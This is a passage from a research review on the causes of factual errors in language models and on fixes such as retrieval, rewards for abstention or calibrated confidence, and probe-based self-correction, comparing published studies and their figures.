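Even the instruction to be factual caused errors. It led Llama to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The story about Bob invites guessing, yet the error rate with it was less than 3 percentage points higher than with that instruction. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt, which weak recall would produce. A model with a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer would get all five random attempts right 59 per cent of the time, so some facts that the models recalled unreliably must have counted as known. The models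 also made about twice as many errors on the Google queries, where they knew fewer of the answers to begin with.

The wrong examples had a larger effect, adding 4 to 15 points. Shaky recall alone does not explain this well. But a base model is trained to continue text, and the most natural continuation of a list of wrong answers is another wrong answer, so the model may have been following the pattern.

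A further instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but no more than about 3 per cent of those on unknown facts. Some of this gap was inevitable because of how the questions were selected. The model had already answered every known question correctly under another prompt and failed every unknown question six times.

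Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tried steering instead, adding the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers at 48 attention heads. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors on known trivia facts and 5 to 7 per cent on unknown ones. The smaller gap suggests that the distinction is real but that the six-answer test is an imperfect way to draw it.

The 2024 study also trained detectors on the two kinds of error, including one that classified answers as correct, wrong even though the model knew the answer, or wrong because it didn't. This detector was right about half the time with the milder prompts and 60 to 70 per cent of the time after the wrong examples, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the kind of error, but not enough to identify it reliably.

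Researchers often train error detectors on plausible wrong answers written by another model. These detectors were worse at finding errors on known facts than detectors trained on the model's own errors. A detector trained on the model's own errors could even give some warning before the model answered, when the usual type did no better than chance. This makes sense because models fail on different questions. Among facts that two models both knew, their sets of errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets.

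### Errors made with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are unsure of their answers when they get a known fact wrong. They used three measures of certainty. The first was the probability of the answer's first token, and the second was the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third was semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

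Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors on known facts counted as "certain" under the cut-off. *HACK* gives a similar range, 9 to 43 per cent, for 56 prompts that are more natural. These prompts caused errors on at most 11 per cent of known questions, so certain errors affected no more than about 5 per cent of those questions. Training a model as an assistant seems to make its errors more certain. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty was no lower in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 9 billion.

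Having a model abstain when it is uncertain will not prevent these errors. This is partly true by definition, since the errors were identified by the model's high certainty, but methods that used a different measure of certainty also missed them. A stricter cut-off would catch more of them but would also reject right answers, many of which have low certainty too. When Simhi and colleagues scored several methods on the certain errors alone, prompting the model to reflect did worst, followed by uncertainty measures. Probes did better, and one trained mostly on certain errors improved on the existing methods by 1 to 5 points.

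The researchers argue that these errors form a distinct group, because the same questions tended to produce them under different prompts. On Natural Questions, the overlap between prompts was 13 to 41 per cent, compared with 4 to 14 per cent for random sets of errors. But rewording a prompt is less likely to change a wrong answer that has a high probability, so high-certainty errors would overlap more even if they had the same cause as the rest.

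These experiments show that recall can fail without a near tie between answers. A model can rank a wrong answer far above the right one under one prompt, even though it gave the right answer six times out of six under another.

### Knowing a fact and applying it

A familiar pattern in a question can also lead a model to contradict facts it has learned. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. A simplified example describes a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity, and the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The phrase "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein, but the word "not" rules him out.

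They also asked the models two direct questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist, to separate knowing the fact from applying it. The models had no search tools.

| Model | Wrong choice of scientist | Wrong choice when both direct answers were right | Share of wrong choices where both direct answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 11% | 6% | 45% |
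| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 24% | 19% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 12% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10% | 6% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 2% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3% | 3% | 80% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek chose wrongly on a third of the questions for which it had given both facts correctly. Random guessing would be wrong on half, so having the facts helped surprisingly little. Reasoning removed most of these errors in DeepSeek and Claude but made little difference to GPT and Gemini. (Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others'.) When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors. The models could evidently follow the wording but had trouble retrieving the deciding fact while comparing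 two people.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often the model saw each link in training. In their theory, when the prompt offers two candidate answers,

P(familiar wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≈ (frequency of the misleading link / frequency of the right link) × (strength of the misleading answer given its link / strength of the right answer given its link)

The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two links. But the deciding fact is in the prompt to change that balance, so the theory assumes much of the failure it is meant to explain.

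Hu and colleagues' data also count against the simplest version of this explanation, that models choose the more famous person. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61 per cent of questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those. At high effort, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8 per cent of them and 14 per cent of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that a person's links to a particular award, role or field matter more than fame. They could not measure how often such links appear in the training text, so this remains a conjecture.

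The same thing can happen when there is no fact to recall. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models choose walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini to 36 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning.

### How one mistake leads to another

Text that the model has already written can also lead it to a wrong answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether a list of flights connected two cities, or whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college.

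Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, before any reasoning, and then generated false claims that supported their wrong answers. For instance, GPT-4 incorrectly answered that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a new session, it answered that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. In new sessions, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent.

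Only the senator questions test recall of facts. The right verdict on a false claim was always "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could inflate these figures. But in the Hale case GPT-4 also gave the correct college, so it could recall the fact. The false claim followed from the "Yes" it had already written. The models got every senator question right when the researchers asked them to reason first.

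Models that reason before answering are less likely to begin with a wrong answer and then justify it, but they can still build on other mistakes in a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long answers against web sources. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, with about 50 per cent of claims unsupported after an unsupported claim and about 29 per cent after a supported one.

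Larger models are less reliable, as the paper's title suggests, only in the sense that their answers get worse faster. On one set of prompts, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 11 per cent at the start of an answer to about 28 per cent at the end. The smallest model's error rate was much higher throughout, rising from 63 to about 72 per cent.

Errors could also cluster because an answer moves from familiar matters to obscure ones. To address this, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and also tested an intervention. A stronger model scored candidates for each next token, and the method lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed by an unusual amount. Applying this only in the gap after a false claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the false claims that would have come next. However, the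 intervention may also have prevented errors by bringing in the stronger model's better knowledge. A cleaner test would replace the first false claim with a true one, change nothing else, and check whether the next claim was more likely to be true.

Uncertainty, as measured by semantic entropy, is also a weaker sign of error after the first mistake. It was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A detector that relies on it could catch the first error and miss the ones that follow.

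Models also answer less accurately when someone else has put a mistake in the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) adds either a true or a false statement to questions about science and programming. With the false statement, the accuracy of 18 models was on average 7.7 points lower, and they seldom both corrected the statement and reached the right answer. Larger models often lost more points, but their accuracy was also higher to begin with. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters lost 4 and 8 points, about 15 per cent of their accuracy in both cases. In Llama 3.1, however, the proportion rose from 7 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 15 per cent in the 70-billion one.

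The evidence on reasoning traces comes mostly from mathematics. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 89 per cent of 484 wrong answers as cases where the model made an early mistake and then kept producing reasoning to support it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats error as a state that develops over many steps rather than a single event.

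Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models less factual overall. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on how completely developers carry out the training. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources on the question for a comparison under matched conditions in which a change improved reasoning but made factual claims less reliable, and found none.

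### Can one inequality explain every error?

All these cases might be contests between associations. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* develops this into a general theory. Its basic unit is the subsequence, a group of words or tokens that appear in order in the prompt but not necessarily next to each other. The association between such a group and an answer is

association = log [P(answer appears, given that the prompt contains the group) / P(answer appears)]

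Suppose a singer's name appears in 1 per cent of all outputs, but in 20 per cent of those whose prompts contain a certain group of words. The association is log 20, or about 3. If the groups act independently,

log P(answer, given the prompt) = sum of the associations of all groups in the prompt + log P(answer)

When two answers are equally common overall, a model is more likely to give the wrong one if the sum of its associations with the prompt is larger. In the paper's example, a model has to complete a sentence about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". It writes "Elton John" instead of "Elvis Crespo". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

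The theory can accommodate every case in this section, as well as missing facts and the reversal curse. An early mistake, for example, adds words that make further mistakes more likely.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because the whole prompt counts as one of its own subsequences. If a few words fail to predict the answer, a defender of the theory can always add a larger group that does. The inequality then means only that the model gave the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, which no experiment could refute.

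A testable version of the theory would use only short groups of words, measure their associations in advance, and predict which answer the model will give when the groups appear in new combinations. If the summed associations often predicted a different answer from the one the model gave, the claim that groups act independently would be false. The inequality also compares only two answers, so it does not explain abstention. To cover refusals like Haiku's, the theory would need to treat declining as a third possible answer with its own associations.

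The experiments do show that a few words can trigger a particular error. The researchers searched for the half of each prompt most strongly associated with a false output, then replaced the other half. The same false output returned 47 per cent of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 20 per cent for the next best method of choosing the words. They also asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper from its web address, and it instead described a well-known paper about an optimisation method called Adam. It still did so when they kept most of the address and replaced the rest of the prompt with random words.

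They also checked the error triggers they found in OLMo 7B against the model's public training text. Triggers that appeared more often in the same training documents as their false outputs tended to produce those outputs more reliably, with a correlation of 0.72. Appearing together accounts for about half of the variation in reliability, which supports the view that many of these links come from training.

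None of this identifies the components that carry the associations. The paper proves that a transformer can represent groups of words as nearly perpendicular vectors, but not that trained models make their errors this way. The theory redescribes errors without giving their mechanism, in the strict sense of an internal process. It is still useful for finding the words that set off a particular error.

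### Do errors build up layer by layer?

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) try to trace competing meanings inside the model. They describe errors as semantic drift, in which the hidden states move gradually away from the correct meaning. In one Qwen3 example, the prompt uses "bank" to mean a river bank, but the financial meaning begins to compete at layer 15 and becomes stronger than the river meaning at some later layer. They consider the error irreversible by layer 28, which they call the commitment layer.

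They attribute this to a fast pathway based on association overpowering a slower one that uses context. To measure the balance, they combine several tracing methods into a network of linked concepts and compute

strength = total weight of the correct contextual pathways / total weight of all active pathways

A model's average strength had a correlation of −0.863 with its error rate. Such a strong correlation is not very surprising, because the formula for strength already measures how far the network favours the correct interpretation. A model whose internal links favour the wrong interpretation will usually give the wrong answer, whatever produced those links.

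The layer at which the wrong answer overtakes the correct one is also weak evidence of a special process, because any winning answer that starts behind must overtake the others at some layer, and correct answers do this too. To show that an error becomes irreversible, researchers would need to restore the correct information before and after the commitment layer and find that only the earlier repair works. Bhatia and colleagues propose interventions at this layer as future work and acknowledge that they haven't causally isolated the two pathways. Their clearest examples also involve ambiguous words, which don't require the model to recall an obscure fact.

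Drift could describe when an association wins, and so add timing to the subsequence theory.

### Is pressure a separate mechanism?

Pressure to answer rather than abstain seems mostly to expose weak recall. It can lead a model to make a false statement when it doesn't know a fact or recalls it unreliably, and scoring that rewards guessing would increase this pressure. But the pressure does not determine which false answer the model gives. The story about Bob fits this view, since openly inviting the model to guess added few errors beyond those that a harmless change of prompt had already caused.

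The pull to agree with earlier text can cause errors even about facts the model can recall. GPT-4 correctly recalled that Hale went to Bowdoin without its own earlier "Yes" in the text. Weak recall poorly explains the error, since changing the earlier text was enough to remove it, and in this sense the pressure to agree is a separate cause.

The current evidence fits better with the prompt or earlier text influencing ordinary recall, sometimes strongly enough to override a fact the model can otherwise produce, than with a separate internal mechanism. The word "Yes" may strengthen the link between Hale and Pennsylvania, after which ordinary recall selects the strongest candidate. The over-compliance neurons that Gao and colleagues found could be a separate component, but nobody has tested whether they cause errors of this kind.

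A stricter experiment could start with facts that a model gets right under many different wordings, then increase the pressure to answer wrongly. If errors disappeared as recall became more secure, the pressure would only be exposing facts the model recalls weakly. If removing a component of the model prevented the errors made under pressure but left ordinary recall and other errors unchanged, that would be good evidence of a separate mechanism.

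## Trials of fixes on different kinds of error

Developers need to know whether pressure or weak recall caused an error mainly if the two need different fixes. A fix can add knowledge the model lacks, help it recall what it has stored, or only change when it answers. A lower error rate doesn't show which of these happened, so the most informative trials sort the errors by kind before trying the fix, or count abstentions separately.

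### Asking again in other words

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all about text and with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 per cent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40 per cent counted any factual error, 21 per cent counted departures from a supplied text, and 4 per cent counted inconsistency within a response. Kim, Gal and colleagues classified 48 of the papers as finding that fixing at least some errors requires new knowledge. Of these, 41 had not tested whether the errors persisted after a change of wording, although some were benchmarks with less reason to do so.

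The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, before describing their own categories to them. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did this. Nineteen chose lacking knowledge versus misapplying it as one of the most important distinctions.

In their own test, Kim and colleagues re-asked questions that a model had got wrong. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, checked that none gave hints, and combined them with several instructions and sampling settings. The questions fell into three groups. The table gives each group's share with ten paraphrases, first with instructions only to answer, and then with an added instruction that allows "I don't know".

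| Label | Kim and colleagues' term | Rule | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-dependent | Semantic illusion | Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent | Confabulation | Never right, never unsure | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | UNK | Never right, unsure at least once | 2% | 32% |

Permission to abstain moved nearly nine in ten persistent errors into the third group. A single "I don't know" under any of the conditions is enough to put an error in that group, so the result doesn't show that the model would usually have declined those questions. The shares come from a filtered selection of TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions, put to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so they don't estimate how common each kind of error is in ordinary use.

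Ten paraphrases seem to be enough, because the labels they produce agree well with those from all 30 (about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). Testing more paraphrases can relabel a persistent error as wording-dependent but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

Kim and colleagues then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. They gave each method only the original question. The table shows averages for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. The correction rate is the share of detected errors that a method turned into right answers.

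| Uncertainty-based methods | Persistent | Wording-dependent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Errors corrected, answer-only labels | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2% | 30% | under 1% |

Methods that bring in external knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of persistent errors, far more than the other methods did. They corrected a larger share of wording-dependent errors. These methods vary; one, for instance, edits facts in the model's parameters, and another passes on evidence from a larger model. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many persistent errors a document containing the answer could correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the method supplied the particular missing fact.

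They also criticise the detectors for flagging expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. This is only partly fair, because each label applies to a question rather than a single response. A model may have answered the original question with a confident falsehood and said "I don't know" only to a paraphrase, in which case a detector would have been right to flag the original answer.

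Among the uncertainty-based detectors, only those that read internal states found persistent errors more easily than wording-dependent errors. If many persistent errors occur when the model has retrieved little about the subject, this result fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that such errors can be detected from hidden states.

### Do the labels guarantee the result?

One could object that persistent errors resist correction by definition. If a model never gives the right answer in dozens of attempts, a method that draws on the same parameters will seldom produce it either. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling and never gave them to the methods. They add that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing, such as those that change how the model picks tokens.

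The reply rules out leakage from the labels to the methods, but the selection effect remains. On a typical wording-dependent question, Llama was right on 13 per cent of the paraphrases and Gemma on 17 per cent. Asking again in different words would therefore correct roughly one such error in seven, and almost no persistent ones. Some of the gap between 30 and 4 per cent would arise even if the methods only resampled the answer. A fair test would use re-asking each question once as the baseline and count only the corrections a method adds to it.

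The rule for wording-dependent errors also lets in lucky guesses. Suppose a model has never stored the fact that Edda Rosvall was born in Kalmar, but picks Kalmar one time in twenty when it guesses a Swedish city. If its guesses were independent, it would have a 40 per cent chance of naming Kalmar at least once in ten paraphrases. The test would then count a storage failure as accessible knowledge. Calderon and colleagues' stricter pass mark guards against this.

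Persistent errors may also just be errors on harder questions, and Kim and colleagues don't appear to control for difficulty. Their results give some reason to suspect this, since even external knowledge worked less well on persistent errors. If these errors concern obscure facts, the right evidence may also be hard to find.

Difficulty and missing knowledge are hard to separate, though, because a fact that few texts mention is both difficult and likely to be missing from a model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and found that nearly all of them were missing from every model. For pairs of models from different families, 75 to 91 per cent of the facts that at least one model lacked were missing from both. Much of that overlap could arise by chance, since two models that each lacked a random 90 per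 cent of the facts would overlap by 82 per cent. For the facts the models did have, chance would give an overlap of only 5 per cent, but the paper found 16 to 61 per cent. So which facts a model has depends partly on the facts themselves, presumably on how often they appear in training text.

A developer can use the labels to choose a fix whether or not difficulty explains the difference between them. To show that there are two distinct types of error, researchers would have to compare persistent and wording-dependent errors about equally rare facts and still find that different fixes work for each.

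### Supplying the missing fact

Retrieval is the most direct way to add knowledge. A search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen3 8B answered 58 per cent of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with retrieved passages and 22 per cent without. Answers to HotpotQA questions usually depend on more than one fact.

An average like this can hide harm to facts the model already had. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measured the effect separately on questions that a model could and could not answer unaided. With passages from an ordinary search, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 percentage points on the unknown questions but lost 51.2 on the known ones. The unknown questions made up 81.5 per cent of the total, so

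net change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Using retrieval on every question made the model slightly worse. Going by the same figures, the model would have gained 6.5 points if the developer could have used retrieval only on the unknown questions. Even with ideal passages, the model lost 41.6 points on known questions and gained only 4.2 overall. The losses may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model started with a perfect score on the known questions and could only fall, and because exact-match scoring could reject a right answer in different words.

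Instructions can cause similar losses. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was instructed to answer only from the supplied text. Retrieval replaced the model's own knowledge instead of adding to it, and the model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with good ones. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but with them it said it did not have enough information. When the researchers supplied true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

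Fine-tuning can also supply facts, by training the model further on examples that contain them. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples with facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to make false statements about other facts rose in proportion.

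*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* summarises two explanations from later work. One is that a model trained to answer unfamiliar examples confidently learns to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way, so fine-tuning changes when the model answers. The other is that the newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so fine-tuning also creates new false associations. Under either explanation, adding a fact like this can repair one error and cause others.

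### Rewarding abstention

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Their training method samples several responses to the same question and scores each one against the group:

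advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one response abstains and scores 0, and the other is wrong and scores −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1, and training makes abstention more likely. If abstentions were scored the same as wrong answers, both responses would get −1 and the model would learn nothing from the pair. If most of the sampled answers are right, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. Each group is therefore a small version of the re-asking test, and training on it encourages the model to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong.

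The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B. Wei and colleagues trained the model on only one of the four. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Training | Documents supplied? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | No | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | No | 25% | 75% | 0% |
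| Rewarded for accuracy only | No | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Abstention treated as neutral | No | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| None beyond the released model | Yes | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | Yes | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | Yes | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Abstention treated as neutral | Yes | 44% | 19% | 37% |

Without documents, training that treated abstention as neutral removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. Almost all of the removed errors became abstentions, so the training mainly changed whether the model answers. Accuracy fell more for Qwen2.5 7B, from 23 to 19 per cent.

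The accuracy-only reward raised right answers by nearly 5 points, but guessing is enough to explain this gain without any improvement in recall. The model stopped abstaining, so it answered an extra 15 per cent of the questions. About 31 per cent of those answers would have to be right to produce the gain, and the original model was right on 38 per cent of the questions it attempted. When the model was given documents, right answers rose by over 14 points while abstentions fell by only 8, so the training must also have taught it to use the documents better.

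Without documents, the fine-tuned model's error rate was about 22 points higher than the original's. Roughly 15 of those points came from questions the original declined to answer, and the other 7 from questions it answered correctly.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that such rewards leave knowledge unchanged. The reward is 1 if nothing in a response contradicts web documents retrieved for checking, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a right answer. A penalty for departing from the original model discourages the trained model from abstaining on everything. The model does not see the documents when it answers.

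Training cut Qwen3 8B's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, from 71 to 27 per cent when the model was free to abstain. When it had to give its best guess to every question, its accuracy was 20.2 per cent before training and 20.6 per cent after. The model had learned to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong, but was hardly better at producing right ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

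Rewarding abstention can also fail. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 4B cut its wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, but it abstained on 41 per cent of questions and lost some right answers. A smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, ended up abstaining on every question under the same reward. On open-ended questions the method failed because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that the training had almost no abstentions to reward.

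*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which a fixed reward causes a model to abstain too much early in training and never recover. The formula for the advantage helps explain this, because once every response to a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and nothing pushes the model to try answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such failures and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme, since a scoring rule can favour the right final behaviour and still fail to lead a model to it.

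### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard penalty for poor probability estimates:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its best policy is to state q = p, and its expected reward is then

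p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model gains by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting how likely that is.

The logarithmic score, another penalty, also rewards well-calibrated confidence but can reduce accuracy to zero. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, even if the model correctly states its confidence as 30 per cent. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0. On a toy task where most answers were uncertain, the model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, which left it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4 per cent accuracy with almost no calibration error.

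Rewarding abstention or calibration helps by warning the user, not by adding facts, so it depends on the model having some sign that an answer is doubtful. Association errors may be a weak point, since Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked on only a third of them. However, Wei and colleagues found fewer wrong answers among Llama's high-confidence responses, which suggests that their reward affected some confident errors, though they did not sort those errors by cause.

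### Training for better recall or correction

Fewer fixes aim at recall itself. Of these, thinking before answering has the best support, from Gekhman and colleagues. Developers can also reward recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) investigates reinforcement learning on short factual answers with no reasoning steps, so any gain should come mostly from recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning before an answer, also without documents. Any such gain needs to be checked with the control that Chen and colleagues used, which compares forced guesses before and after training, because rewarding only right answers also teaches a model to stop abstaining.

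In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct itself, using probes that read signals inside the model. The model wrote long answers on subjects such as law and biology. One probe located the factual claims in each answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored how good the retraction or correction was, and those scores became the reward. The researchers trained all the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims using web search. Using probes for the reward cost about a ninetieth as much as having Gemini grade every response.

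The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model writing more accurately to begin with, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved flagged claims. The remaining 35 came from keeping those retractions and corrections in the answer while the model wrote the rest, which led it to make fewer false claims there. This fits the earlier evidence that one mistake makes the next more likely, although the retractions may also have made the model more cautious in general.

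At test time the probes caught 56 per cent of the false claims. The model corrected 22 per cent of those it was alerted to, retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent, so it replaced about one in eight of all the false claims with a true one. The corrections look like improved recall, because the model made them without access to the web. The retractions are a form of abstention. The 44 per cent that the probes missed may be mostly association errors, since these are hard to detect, but Prasad and colleagues didn't test this.

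### Trade-offs between fixes

A fix for one kind of error may make another worse. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,448 questions designed to separate four kinds of failure. Two are knowledge errors, where the model has stored wrong or outdated information, and missing knowledge, where it lacks the information. The other two are reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions, on tasks that need little or no recall. The table shows error rates for versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

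| Version | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one example in the prompt | 43% | 12% | 35% | 95% |
| Base model, three examples | 43% | 12% | 35% | 95% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 39% | 12% | 34% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 67% | 30% | 62% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on worked mathematical reasoning cut mathematical errors by 6 points but raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. Adding examples to the prompt changed very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that common fixes strengthen one part of the process and can weaken others.

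The result is better evidence about the risks of narrow training than about reasoning models in general. It comes from one small model trained on one set of mathematics problems, and the model still got 89 per cent of the harder mathematics wrong. Training does not always cause this damage. Chen and colleagues' model averaged 61.6 on ten tests of general ability before training and 62.2 after, and Prasad and colleagues' model scored about the same as the original on standard tests.

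PRISM sorts errors by the type of question and does not check what each model has stored. Its tests of missing knowledge include invented subjects and recent news, where a model probably lacks the facts. Its tests of knowledge errors include common misconceptions and people who share a name. A model could fail on those because it stored a falsehood, confused two people, or never learned the right answer.

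### Which distinctions predict a fix?

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide factual errors into kinds. A distinction is useful to developers if it lets them predict which fix will work, but few studies have directly tested whether the proposed distinctions do.

| Distinction | How researchers measure it | Fix it predicts | Have they tested the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-dependent or persistent (Kim and colleagues) | Ask in about ten equivalent wordings | Rewording or resampling for the first, outside knowledge for the second | Yes, with 14 methods on two models, but without a control for difficulty |
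| Known or unknown, certain or uncertain (Simhi and colleagues) | Six answers to the plain question, then a changed prompt and a measure of certainty | Steering for known facts, new knowledge for unknown ones | Partly: steering corrected 13–21% of known trivia errors and 5–7% of unknown ones |
| Encoded or not encoded (Calderon and colleagues) | Supply the article that leads up to the fact | Thinking for encoded facts, more training text for the rest | Partly: thinking recovered 40–65% of encoded facts and under 20% of others |
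| Association or unassociated (Cheang and colleagues) | Block attention to the subject | Outside checks for association errors, refusal training for the rest | Refusal training yes, outside checks no |
| Enrichment or extraction (Yu and colleagues) | See whether the right answer ranks highly in MLP outputs | Repair of the step that failed | No: one method repaired both steps and the results were not separated |
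| Answerable or not without documents (*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*) | Ask without passages first | Retrieval only for unknown facts | Gains and losses yes, selective retrieval no |
| Stored wrongly or missing (Wu and colleagues) | Use different types of question | Different training for each | Three strategies on one model |

The best-supported prediction is that fixes drawing on the model's own parameters work better when the model can produce the fact at all. Different research groups measured this ability with paraphrases, repeated answers and supporting text, and all found this difference. Its size is uncertain because all of them selected the "known" group partly by the model's earlier successes.

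Cheang and colleagues' distinction concerns whether the model can be taught to notice the error. It is separate from the other distinctions, since a strong association can produce a confident wrong answer whether or not the model has stored the right one. Choosing a fix can therefore require knowing both whether the fact is available and whether anything signals that the answer is doubtful.

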